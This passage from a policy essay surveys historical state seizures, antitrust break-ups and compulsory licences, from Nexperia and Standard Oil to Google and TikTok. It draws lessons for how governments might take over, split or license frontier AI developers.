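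Production recovered most of the way within about a year, which seemed to vindicate Chávez, but then began a long decline. The dismissals were not the only cause. The government spent PDVSA's money on social programmes instead of wells, and in 2007 it imposed terms on foreign partners that led ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips to leave. Output had already halved by the time the United States imposed sanctions on the company in January 2019. An oilfield, like a trained model, keeps working for a while after the people who developed it have gone, so a government can believe for several years that it did not need them.

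### Nexperia: two halves of one production line

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act against it, the first use of that law since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister acted because the chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order let the ministry block or reverse the company's decisions (Calatayud and Kirby, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, 2025). The minister did not take any shares.

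A second intervention began inside the company, when members of Nexperia's board asked an Amsterdam court for emergency measures. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. A Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, loses only its majority of the votes while the case continues. The court therefore separated voting power from ownership within days, without a purchase.

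The trouble was that Nexperia made wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester, but relied on plants in Asia to cut them up and to package and test the chips. One of those plants, in the Chinese city of Dongguan, accounted for about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

China prohibited certain exports by Nexperia's Chinese arm on 4 October. Two weeks later Nexperia stopped paying its Chinese staff and cut their access to its systems, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *Wingtech rebuts Nexperia claims as control fight threatens global chip supply* (2025). The Chinese arm took over the local operations and formally broke with headquarters. Headquarters then stopped sending wafers. The European side still had wafers but had lost its largest packaging plant, in Dongguan,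 which now had no wafers to package.

The minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025, after talks with China, as a "constructive step" in response to measures the Chinese authorities had taken to secure chip supplies. The two halves remained separate, and the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation, noting that the split had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk.

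Each half has since tried to build what it lost. The European half removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts with effect from October 2025. It booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses as a result (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026), more than half of its 2024 revenue of $2.06 billion. Nexperia reports revenue without China of $300 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $356 million in the second (Nexperia, 2026), with a profit in both. Revenue rose to $389 million in the third quarter, about three quarters of the 2024 quarterly average. Part of that recovery reflects strong demand from data centres, which would have helped any chipmaker. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that by October the company had installed packaging capacity for about 55 billion units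 a year in Malaysia and the Philippines, compared with the more than 100 billion it shipped before the split. Public money has helped a little, through a $60 million loan from a public-private investment fund (van Gerven, *Nexperia receives $60M loan to scale global chip capacity*, 2026).

The Chinese half has also survived. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), on a Chinese state news site, reports that its chief executive, John Chang, announced in August 2026 that it had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months and that nearly all of its production was now local. If Dongguan used to ship 70% of about 100 billion chips a year, that is roughly three fifths of the old pace. The claim about local production looks premature, because a month later the head of the Chinese business told Yicai that its three main product lines would have a complete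 domestic supply chain only by the end of the year. But the business has moved to larger wafers, which each hold more than twice as many chips, and has cut some prices. The Dutch intervention may have left Wingtech with a more modern factory than it had before.

Neither side's courts can settle the dispute. In July 2026, China and the Netherlands agreed to leave it to talks between the companies (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). Within weeks, a Chinese court had frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, its parent company (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*).

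On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials it had appointed sound out new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that those officials had proposed a plan under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would buy control of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing a split or trying to expropriate anyone. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and insists that the ruling has no legal effect within China.

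The minister intervened to keep crucial knowledge and production available to Europe. The wafer plants and European research centres are still there, and might not have been if the transfers had continued. But car makers faced the shortage that the order was supposed to prevent, and the Netherlands now controls less of Nexperia's production chain than it could regulate, at least on paper, in September 2025.

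### What American law has allowed

A government also needs the legal power to take a company, and American presidents have only limited power to do so. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, that Truman could not do this without authority from Congress. The owners got their mills back, and the strike went ahead.

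The ruling limits presidents acting alone and leaves Congress free to authorise a seizure by law. It would also protect an AI developer less than it protected the steelmakers. The government could undo the seizure of a mill by returning it, but if officials copied a model's weights during a 55-day seizure, the developer could not be sure they had deleted every copy.

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 army funding act that allowed the president to take control of transport in wartime. Freight had by then jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports. The government ran most of the network as one system, largely with the existing managers and workers. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings over three recent years and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

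The trains kept running, although the Treasury lost more than a billion dollars. The railway unions wanted the lines to stay in public hands under the Plumb Plan, but Congress returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920. The owners had accepted the takeover because it came with secure income and a promised end, and those terms also made it temporary. AI owners would probably bargain for the same terms in an emergency, so a takeover then may not shift control permanently.

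### Which takeovers are missing from the record

These cases probably make seizure look easier than it would be for an AI company, because states mostly took assets they expected to be able to run, such as mines, oilfields and railways. Suppose that, of 100 possible targets, 40 are simple and a state would succeed with 90% of them, while 60 are complicated and it would succeed with only 20%. Governments that attempt only the simple ones will have a 90% success rate, which is much higher than they would achieve with the rest. Manufacturers with hard-to-copy know-how, who kept their ownership in the studies behind the obsolescing bargain, belong mainly in the complicated group.

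Kobrin's database also counts only forced divestments that took place, so it omits cases where a government considered taking a company but gave up because it saw that the engineers would leave. Attempts that collapsed early are easy to miss too. Truman's seizure would not appear anyway, because the database covers only foreign firms in developing countries.

The gaps can also hide successes, as when the threat of nationalisation was enough to make a company accept higher taxes or a state director on its board. The link with prices suggests that governments did not choose targets purely on their ability to run them, since a boom could tempt them to seize companies they would run badly. The record is therefore biased by an unknown amount, and we can't use it to estimate the probability that seizing an AI developer would work.

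### What the working assets had in common

Physical possession was the weakest predictor of what a state was left with. Iran held its oilfields and refinery throughout, and China holds the Dongguan plant. But Iran still had to find new buyers and tankers, and the plant a new source of wafers, because outsiders controlled the old ones. The plant found domestic suppliers within a year, while Iran never found enough customers.

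Keeping the staff mattered more, though it was not enough by itself. Aramco and the American railways kept their staff and continued to operate. PDVSA lost half its workforce and declined slowly, and other mistakes added to the damage. The former owners' incentives also made a large difference. Aramco's former owners went on earning money from Saudi oil, and the railway companies had a guaranteed income and a date for the return of their lines. Anglo-Iranian and Wingtech had strong reasons to fight, and foreign governments supported them.

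Takeovers have therefore been most likely to succeed where the state could keep the experienced staff, obtain every input and reach customers without the former owner's help, or could pay that owner enough to keep helping. Time also helped, but Saudi Arabia could spend fifteen years on its takeover only because oil extraction changed little between 1973 and 1988. A data centre with a domestic electricity supply meets most of these conditions until its chips need replacing. A frontier developer whose researchers can resign, whose chips come from abroad and whose weights can run in another country is closer to Nexperia, and a state that seized it might end up competing with the part of the company it did not control.

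## Antitrust break-ups and forced sales

A government that does not want to run a company can ask a court to divide it. American antitrust law offers two kinds of remedy against an illegal monopoly. A structural remedy splits the company or makes it sell a part. A conduct remedy regulates the company's behaviour, for example by banning exclusive contracts or making it share data with rivals. Only a structural remedy moves the asset itself to someone else. A conduct remedy requires officials to check for years that the owner is obeying.

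### What a court must find

A court can break up a company under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 only if the government proves that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals. A monopoly won with a better product is legal, so an AI developer that only built the best model would have broken no antitrust law, however much control it held.

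A split also requires more than proof of a violation, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Google's search business sets out the further tests. Courts traditionally use splits to undo mergers, and they have split companies that grew on their own only after finding that milder remedies would probably fail. The government also needs clearer evidence than usual that the illegal acts, rather than skill or luck, preserved the monopoly. The remedy must fit the wrong, so a court should not take away a whole product because the company misused one feature of it.

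Judges also consider whether a company has parts that can be separated. In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski refused to divide United Shoe Machinery into three because it had one factory, one foundry, one laboratory and one workforce. He imposed milder terms instead. In 1968 the Supreme Court told the lower court to consider stronger measures because competition had not returned ten years after the judgment. A court can therefore revisit a failed remedy, but in this case it did so 21 years after the government sued.

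The main American cases have all taken years. TikTok moved faster because Congress ordered the sale by law.

| Case | Start | Decision on a split or sale | Outcome | Time from start to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Suit, November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld the split, May 1911 | 34 companies, December 1911 | 5 years |
| AT&T | Suit, November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982 | AT&T and seven regional companies, January 1984 | 9 years |
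| Microsoft | Suit, May 1998 | Judge ordered a split, June 2000; appeals court cancelled it, June 2001 | Conduct rules, November 2002 | 4½ years |
| Google search | Suit, October 2020 | Judge refused a sale, September 2025 | Conduct rules, February 2026; appeals pending | 5¼ years |
| Google advertising technology | Suit, January 2023 | Judge refused a sale, September 2026 | Conduct rules for six years | More than 3½ years |
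| Meta | Suit, December 2020 | Judge found no monopoly, November 2025 | No remedy; appeal pending | – |
| TikTok | Act of Congress, April 2024 | Supreme Court upheld the law, January 2025 | Joint venture, January 2026 | 1¾ years |

### Standard Oil: new companies with the same owners

Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of American oil at the end of the nineteenth century. Rivals such as Texaco and Gulf had cut its share to about two thirds by the time it lost in the Supreme Court. The break-up order required the parent company to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of its stake in each subsidiary.

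The break-up of Standard Oil made John D. Rockefeller richer. In *The Prize*, a history of the oil industry, Daniel Yergin reports that the shares of most successor companies doubled in value within a year. Many of these companies sold in separate regions, and at first they mostly stayed out of each other's territory. The Federal Trade Commission investigated petrol prices a few years later and partly blamed the shareholders the companies had in common. An owner with a stake in every successor gains little when one takes customers from another.

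The managers did gain some independence. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had found that heating heavy oil under pressure yielded far more petrol per barrel. According to Yergin, the directors in New York had refused to pay for the equipment because they thought it might explode. After the split, the Indiana board could decide for itself and built the plant. So the break-up redistributed some control over technology, though only from one group of executives to several others.

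### AT&T: the best evidence for a split

AT&T ran most of America's local telephone networks and nearly all long-distance calls, and it made its own equipment. The government accused it of using the local networks to hold back rivals in the other two businesses. Under the settlement, seven regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept long-distance calls, manufacturing and most of Bell Labs, its research arm. The local networks were fairly easy to separate because AT&T already ran them through 22 operating companies with their own staff, equipment and customers.

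*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), by the economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, compares American patenting in telecommunications before and after the breakup with patenting in other fields, so that a general rise in patents would not count as an effect. Patenting by American inventors rose by 19%, and the increase came from companies outside the Bell System. Bell's successors patented less than before but produced no fewer top inventions.

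This supports the view that AT&T had been holding other inventors back. But patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and digital switching and cheaper chips were transforming telecommunications at the same time. The effects of the split are also hard to separate from those of the rule that came with it, which made local companies connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution reviewed the major monopoly cases that ended in a split or sale and found little sign that these remedies had raised output or cut prices. AT&T was the main exception, since long-distance competition grew quickly and prices fell, but Crandall argued that the equal-connection rule could have achieved this without a break-up. In a later paper, Crandall and Kenneth Elzinga found that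 conduct remedies had seldom helped consumers much either.

These reviews judge break-ups by prices and output, which is reasonable for antitrust but leaves out control. A split could fail to lower prices and still increase the number of organisations that make their own technical decisions. AT&T's split kept that number higher for about two decades. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional companies created by the split, bought its former parent and took the AT&T name.

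In 1982, on the day it settled with AT&T, the Justice Department dropped a monopoly case against IBM that it had begun thirteen years earlier. Small computers were already eroding IBM's position, so it was no longer clear what breaking up the company would fix. Shelanski and Sidak (2001), in *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, argue that the government should question the value of even a winnable case if it has no assurance of an appropriate remedy.

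### Microsoft

In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by obstructing the rival browser Netscape. He ordered it to separate Windows from its other software. A year later the appeals court upheld part of his finding. But it cancelled the split because Jackson had not held a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy or adequately explained his choice, and because the court had narrowed Microsoft's liability. It also removed Jackson from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters.

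The appeals court also warned the next judge that splitting Microsoft might mean duplicating each department instead of sharing the departments out. The company had grown mostly without mergers and, by its own account, had a single sales force, research organisation and headquarters. The government had changed hands by then, and the Bush administration gave up on a break-up within three months of the ruling. Because appeals can take years, a new administration may abandon a break-up before it is carried out.

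### Google search: AI enters the case

The government proved in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. In 2021 alone, Google had paid phone makers, browser companies and others $26.3 billion to be the exclusive default search engine on their products. The government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, the browser Americans use for about a fifth of their searches. Under this proposal, Google would probably also have had to sell its Android operating system if competition had not improved after five years.

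Mehta refused both in September 2025. He found that Google's quality and investment had also helped preserve its monopoly, and that the government had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale. More than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, but the case concerned only the American market. Chrome also relied on Google's computer systems and engineers for sign-in, storage and security. A Google executive testified that a sale would leave "a product that is a shadow of current Chrome".

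That witness had an obvious interest in the answer, but few outsiders knew the product well enough to contradict it. A government that wants to split an AI laboratory would have the same problem, because the people who best understand how the laboratory's parts depend on each other work there. The expected gain in this case was also modest, since the government's own economist estimated that selling Chrome would move about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

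Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. Google must also supply rivals with search results and text adverts for five years. A rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share each year after that, so that it has a reason to build its own search engine.

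Generative AI was a reason both to broaden the remedies and to limit them. No witness at the original trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. Judge Mehta let AI companies qualify for Google's data and barred Google from making exclusive deals for its Gemini app, though he also treated well-funded AI companies as a reason to let Google keep paying for default positions. The government had wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand before the hearing. Mehta also rejected a requirement that Google report new investments.

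ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) defends the refusal to order a break-up. The milder remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of May Google had not had to hand over any data, because a technical committee had yet to set the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for who counts as a competitor (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The two sides have since continued to dispute the details in the district court, where Google accuses the government of overreaching (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

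Both sides have appealed, but the sale of Chrome is no longer at stake. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, the Department of Justice says in a footnote that it does not challenge the ruling on Chrome. It asks only for a ban on Google's payments to distributors, and warns that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its monopoly profits against new AI products. Both sides asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

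### Google's advertising business: no buyer, no sale

The second Google case concerned the software used to sell advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with a Google tool called DFP, and Google's exchange, AdX, auctions it to advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, as a further step, sell DFP.

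Brinkema refused all of this in September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) criticises her reasoning. She faulted the government for not securing a buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business. She also gave weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt this kind of advertising, though she accepted that it had made less progress there than in search.

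During the case, Brinkema had also said that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review of its own, and that a higher court would almost certainly suspend a sale during the appeals, Digiday reported. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* put those appeals at 18 to 30 months, which would have delayed any sale until well into 2028. Conduct rules can start sooner, which was part of their attraction.

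Google now has to let rival exchanges and publisher tools connect to its own on equal terms. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this substantial relief and reports that Google's executives kept offering new concessions on the witness stand. Google made these offers while a sale was still possible, and had much less reason to offer more once the judge had ruled one out. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that the judges in both Google cases found serious violations but left the company's main competitive weapons in place. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the European Commission disagrees with the American court and thinks only a partial sale would fix the same conduct. The Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options.

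### Meta: what eight years did to a case

The FTC sued Meta over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. In theory this was the strongest case for a split, because both products had been separate companies before Meta bought them. But the FTC had let both purchases go ahead at the time, and it sued more than eight years after the Instagram deal.

Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist now, whatever it had been in the past. The FTC lost because TikTok and YouTube had become close competitors. It has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Meta replies that friends' posts, which are central to the market the FTC alleges, now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly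 Charges*, 2026).

If Boasberg's approach stands, delay will usually help the defendant in a fast-changing industry. This is arguably good, since competition may have weakened Meta without a court's help. The Google search case gives reason to doubt that, because Mehta counted future AI competition in Google's favour even though he found that no rival had yet taken market share from it. A frontier developer could nearly always make the same argument by pointing to a rival's next model.

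American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### TikTok: a forced sale of an algorithm

Congress can order a sale without proving a monopoly. In April 2024 it gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The law also barred TikTok, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

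The Supreme Court upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a US ban two days before the deadline. President Donald Trump then postponed enforcement five times, although the law provided for only one extension of up to 90 days. ByteDance also needed China's permission to sell its recommendation algorithm, because China had put such algorithms under export control in 2020.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors, including some existing ByteDance shareholders, took the rest.

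The TikTok joint venture announced that it would retrain, test and update the recommendation system on American users' data, with Oracle hosting the system. The venture also decides which videos to remove in the United States. These powers give it real authority over how an AI system behaves, which ByteDance used to have. But ByteDance still owns the underlying technology, which it licenses to the venture, and still runs TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses.

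The Americans have a copy of the algorithm that they can retrain, but most of the engineers who designed it still work for ByteDance. If those engineers invent something better, the venture will probably have to license that too or fall behind. Some members of Congress questioned whether the licence was compatible with the ban on cooperation. The law named the algorithm, passed with large majorities and was upheld by a unanimous Supreme Court, but it still has not fully separated the algorithm from the people who made it.

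### Splitting a frontier developer

If a court ordered a frontier developer to split into two competing laboratories, it could give each a full copy of the model weights. In a forced sale of Chrome, by contrast, Google would have lost whatever the buyer gained. But the developer's researchers and chips would still have to be divided between the two laboratories.

Dividing an AI company's compute between two new laboratories would set both back. If the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold each year, a laboratory with half the chips would be six months behind where the undivided company would have been. A competitor that had been three months behind would then be three months ahead of both. If that competitor was foreign, the government might withdraw its lawsuit. The effect of splitting the research team is harder to predict, since no AI laboratory has been broken up. It could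 do more damage than dividing the compute, or less, because one of the new laboratories might try an idea that the old management had rejected, as Standard Oil of Indiana did after the Standard Oil break-up.

A second organisation with a copy of the weights could also misuse them or have them stolen, so a court that wanted to limit dangerous abilities would have a reason to leave the model with one organisation.

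Separating a laboratory from its data centres would be simpler, since Anthropic already rents a data centre from a competitor. The new owner of the data centres could rent chips to several developers, much as local telephone companies had to connect every long-distance carrier. Courts could also order a technology company to sell its shares in a rival AI developer, which would be a familiar remedy. They could make a company sell a laboratory it had bought, but only until it merged the laboratory into its own teams. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and combined it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023, which removed the most obvious way to divide the company's AI work.

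Splitting an AI company in two would not by itself change who owns it, however the court divided it. If shareholders received stock in each part, as they did when Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up, the same investors would own both laboratories. To bring in new owners, the court would have to order a sale, and very few buyers could afford either part. At the value implied by the talks about a 5% federal stake, half of OpenAI would cost about $426 billion. Most companies with that much money are themselves large technology companies.

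Antitrust litigation is also slow. A suit filed in December 2026 that moved as fast as the advertising case would reach a decision on remedies in the summer of 2030, before any appeal. Some forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research well before then. The developer would also have replaced the model at issue many times.

Break-ups have worked best on assets that could already operate independently, such as regional telephone networks with their own staff and customers. Courts have been more willing to open a market to rivals than to make a company give up assets. For AI, the most achievable remedy is therefore probably an order requiring a developer to give competitors access to its computing capacity or models on fair terms. That would widen the use of AI and might weaken the developer over time, but the developer would still decide what to train its next model to do.

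## Compulsory licensing and the transfer of know-how

Governments have opened technologies to rivals before, mainly by ordering owners to license their patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, now usually twenty years. A compulsory licence lets certain users use the invention without the owner's permission, normally for a fee. The owner keeps the patent and can still use the invention.

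### Who orders a licence and who sets the fee

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS, sets minimum rules for members. It lets each country choose which authority grants compulsory licences and on what grounds, but Article 31 sets conditions. The applicant must first have tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms, though a government can waive this step in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. The compulsory licence must be non-exclusive and mainly serve the domestic market. The owner receives "adequate remuneration", which depends on the economic value of the licence, and can ask a court or another independent authority to review both the licence and the fee.

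Article 31 is stricter about semiconductors. A country may license chip technology only for public non-commercial use, or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. So a government could not license a chip designer's patents to a commercial rival merely because AI chips were scarce.

The United States has a faster procedure for the government's own needs. Under section 1498 of title 28, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, the federal government, or a contractor acting with its consent, can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can't stop the use but can later sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same section covers copyright and chip layouts, but not claims that arise abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice relied on that exception when a patent owner sued over methods that Lockheed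 Martin had allegedly used.

Both laws permit people to use an invention, but neither requires the owner to teach them how. Two historical episodes show how useful the permission is by itself.

### German chemistry: a gain that took most of a decade

At the end of the First World War, the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from enemy owners, most of them German. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of these patents to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used the episode to test whether access to foreign inventions makes a country's own inventors more productive. Access might instead have made them less productive, since a firm that can cheaply copy a product has less reason to develop another.

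The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena examined 7,248 subclasses in chemistry, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. Using almost 129,000 patents granted between 1875 and 1939, they compared how American patenting changed after 1918 in those 336 subclasses and in the others. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemistry as a whole, so this comparison should largely remove their effects.

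American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence. The average subclass produced 0.62 a year, so this was an increase of about a quarter. Moser and Voena put the effect at around 20% after allowing for their other tests.

Moser and Voena also checked whether inventors from other countries had become more active in the same subclasses, and found that French chemists, who could not use the American licences, had not. The patent office files many inventions under several subclasses, and counting only the main one reduced the estimated increase to 8%. Their simplest test could not distinguish this smaller increase from zero, but a test based on the number of licences could.

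The gain also came late, first becoming statistically clear in patents granted in 1927 and reaching its full size in the early 1930s. Allowing for the patent office's processing time, the largest increase in applications began six to nine years after firms had received most of the licences.

Historical accounts help to explain the delay. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired the machines and patents of the German firm Bayer, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and the patents were very hard to follow. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia gave precise temperatures and pressures but left out details of the catalyst. American firms needed nearly ten years to reproduce the process.

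Under TRIPS, patent applicants must now disclose enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. That makes BASF's trick harder, but a disclosed process that works in a laboratory can still fail in a factory.

Firms did eventually learn by making the products. Each licence that Du Pont held raised its own later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another company. (Du Pont chose which patents to license, so this may partly reflect where it already planned to do research.)

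Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied the German side of the same episode and found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention there, although patent owners often argue that such licences discourage it. This is reassuring about a single wartime seizure, but an AI developer that expected to lose every future model in the same way would have much more reason to cut its spending.

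### Bell in 1956: free patents and a closed market

The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made equipment for AT&T's telephone group, the Bell System. This was long before the case that broke Bell up. The Defense Department lobbied for Bell, and the parties settled in January 1956 without a split. Bell had to license 7,820 existing patents (1.3% of all unexpired American patents) free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. It could charge reasonable royalties for later patents. Licensees of those later patents had to offer Bell their own relevant patents on similar terms (Gilbert 2019).

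*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares Bell's patents with others of the same age and technology class that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement.

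Individual inventors and young and small firms accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations of Bell's patents. Their citations of these patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Large companies could already get licences by offering Bell their own patents in exchange, which a start-up usually could not. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had such arrangements and did not cite Bell's patents any more than before. This makes it unlikely that the increase happened only because the technologies had become more popular.

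Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, as the published version of the study confirms (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's technology but could hardly sell it, because Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. In other industries, Bell owned useful patents but sold no products, and the settlement barred it from entering them.

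A frontier developer is closer to Bell's position in telephony, because it sells its own model to existing customers. A rival with a licence would still have to win those customers, and might find it easier to build products that the developer does not offer.

Bell's transistor suggests how much an owner's help can add. With the lawsuit still pending, Bell's managers wanted to look cooperative, so in 1952 they offered to license it on standard terms. They invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day symposium that included a tour of the transistor factory. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 52%, and abolishing the royalties in 1956 made little further difference.

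Watzinger and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the 52%, because few other inventions were comparable to the transistor. Their data also cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the licence. However, the settlement had a smaller effect among foreign companies, which could also use Bell's patents for free after 1956 but received no technical assistance.

### Vaccines: what happens when the owner won't teach

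In October 2020 the American company Moderna promised not to enforce its covid-related patents while the pandemic lasted. The promise gave other manufacturers something close to a free licence, but Moderna did not offer to show them how to make its vaccine.

The World Health Organization announced a technology transfer hub in South Africa in June 2021 to spread the production of mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into cells. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to share their know-how with the hub. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, decided to copy Moderna's vaccine from public information. Scientists at Stanford had already worked out its genetic sequence from the vaccine left in used vials and published it.

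By February 2022 Afrigen had made its copy of the vaccine in laboratory quantities. It still had to develop a reliable manufacturing process, find ways to test each batch and satisfy regulators. When the World Health Organization declared the emergency over in May 2023, nobody had tested the copy on people.

By contrast, Moderna transferred its process to its own contractor, the Swiss manufacturer Lonza, under an agreement signed in May 2020. Lonza was making the vaccine's active ingredient in Switzerland by early 2021. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of know-how, because Lonza was also larger and more experienced than Afrigen. The hub did train manufacturers in other countries, a lasting benefit much like American chemists' eventual mastery of German dyes, but it came too late for the emergency that had prompted it.

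The European Union has since created a compulsory licence for emergencies. The European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025) describes the licence as a way to supply member states with essential products during a crisis. The regulation took effect on 19 January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The licence is a last resort for cases where the patent holder and the prospective licensee cannot agree, and the European Commission sets the fee and the payment timetable, EUbusiness reports.

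The regulation does not oblige companies to share know-how. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill*, reported that negotiators had explicitly ruled out such an obligation, even in emergencies, and called the text a win for companies like Pfizer and Moderna. ECTA (2025), an association of trade mark lawyers, asks whether a licensee could demand know-how without which a patent is useless by invoking Article 13, under which owners and licensees must not undermine the licensing process. The explicit exclusion makes that argument hard to win. The law also leaves out gas, chips and defence products, according to a statement by the Council of the EU that Cibeles republished. Europe could therefore repeat the experience of the South African hub in the next pandemic, and could not use this law to obtain AI chips.

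### What an AI licence would have to contain

Existing licensing law was not designed for an AI company's main asset, the weights of its best models. Developers keep these weights secret instead of patenting them, and Article 31 does not cover trade secrets. Section 1498 would protect federal agencies from an injunction if they used a developer's patents or copyrighted code, but it gives them no right to demand the weights. Congress could create that right, but the government might have to compensate the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution.

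Such a law would need to specify what the developer must hand over. The weights are only the first item.

| Part of the licence | What it allows | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the software to run them | Running and adapting the current model | Newer models soon overtake it |
| Chips, or rented time on them | Serving many users | The developer may have reserved most of the supply |
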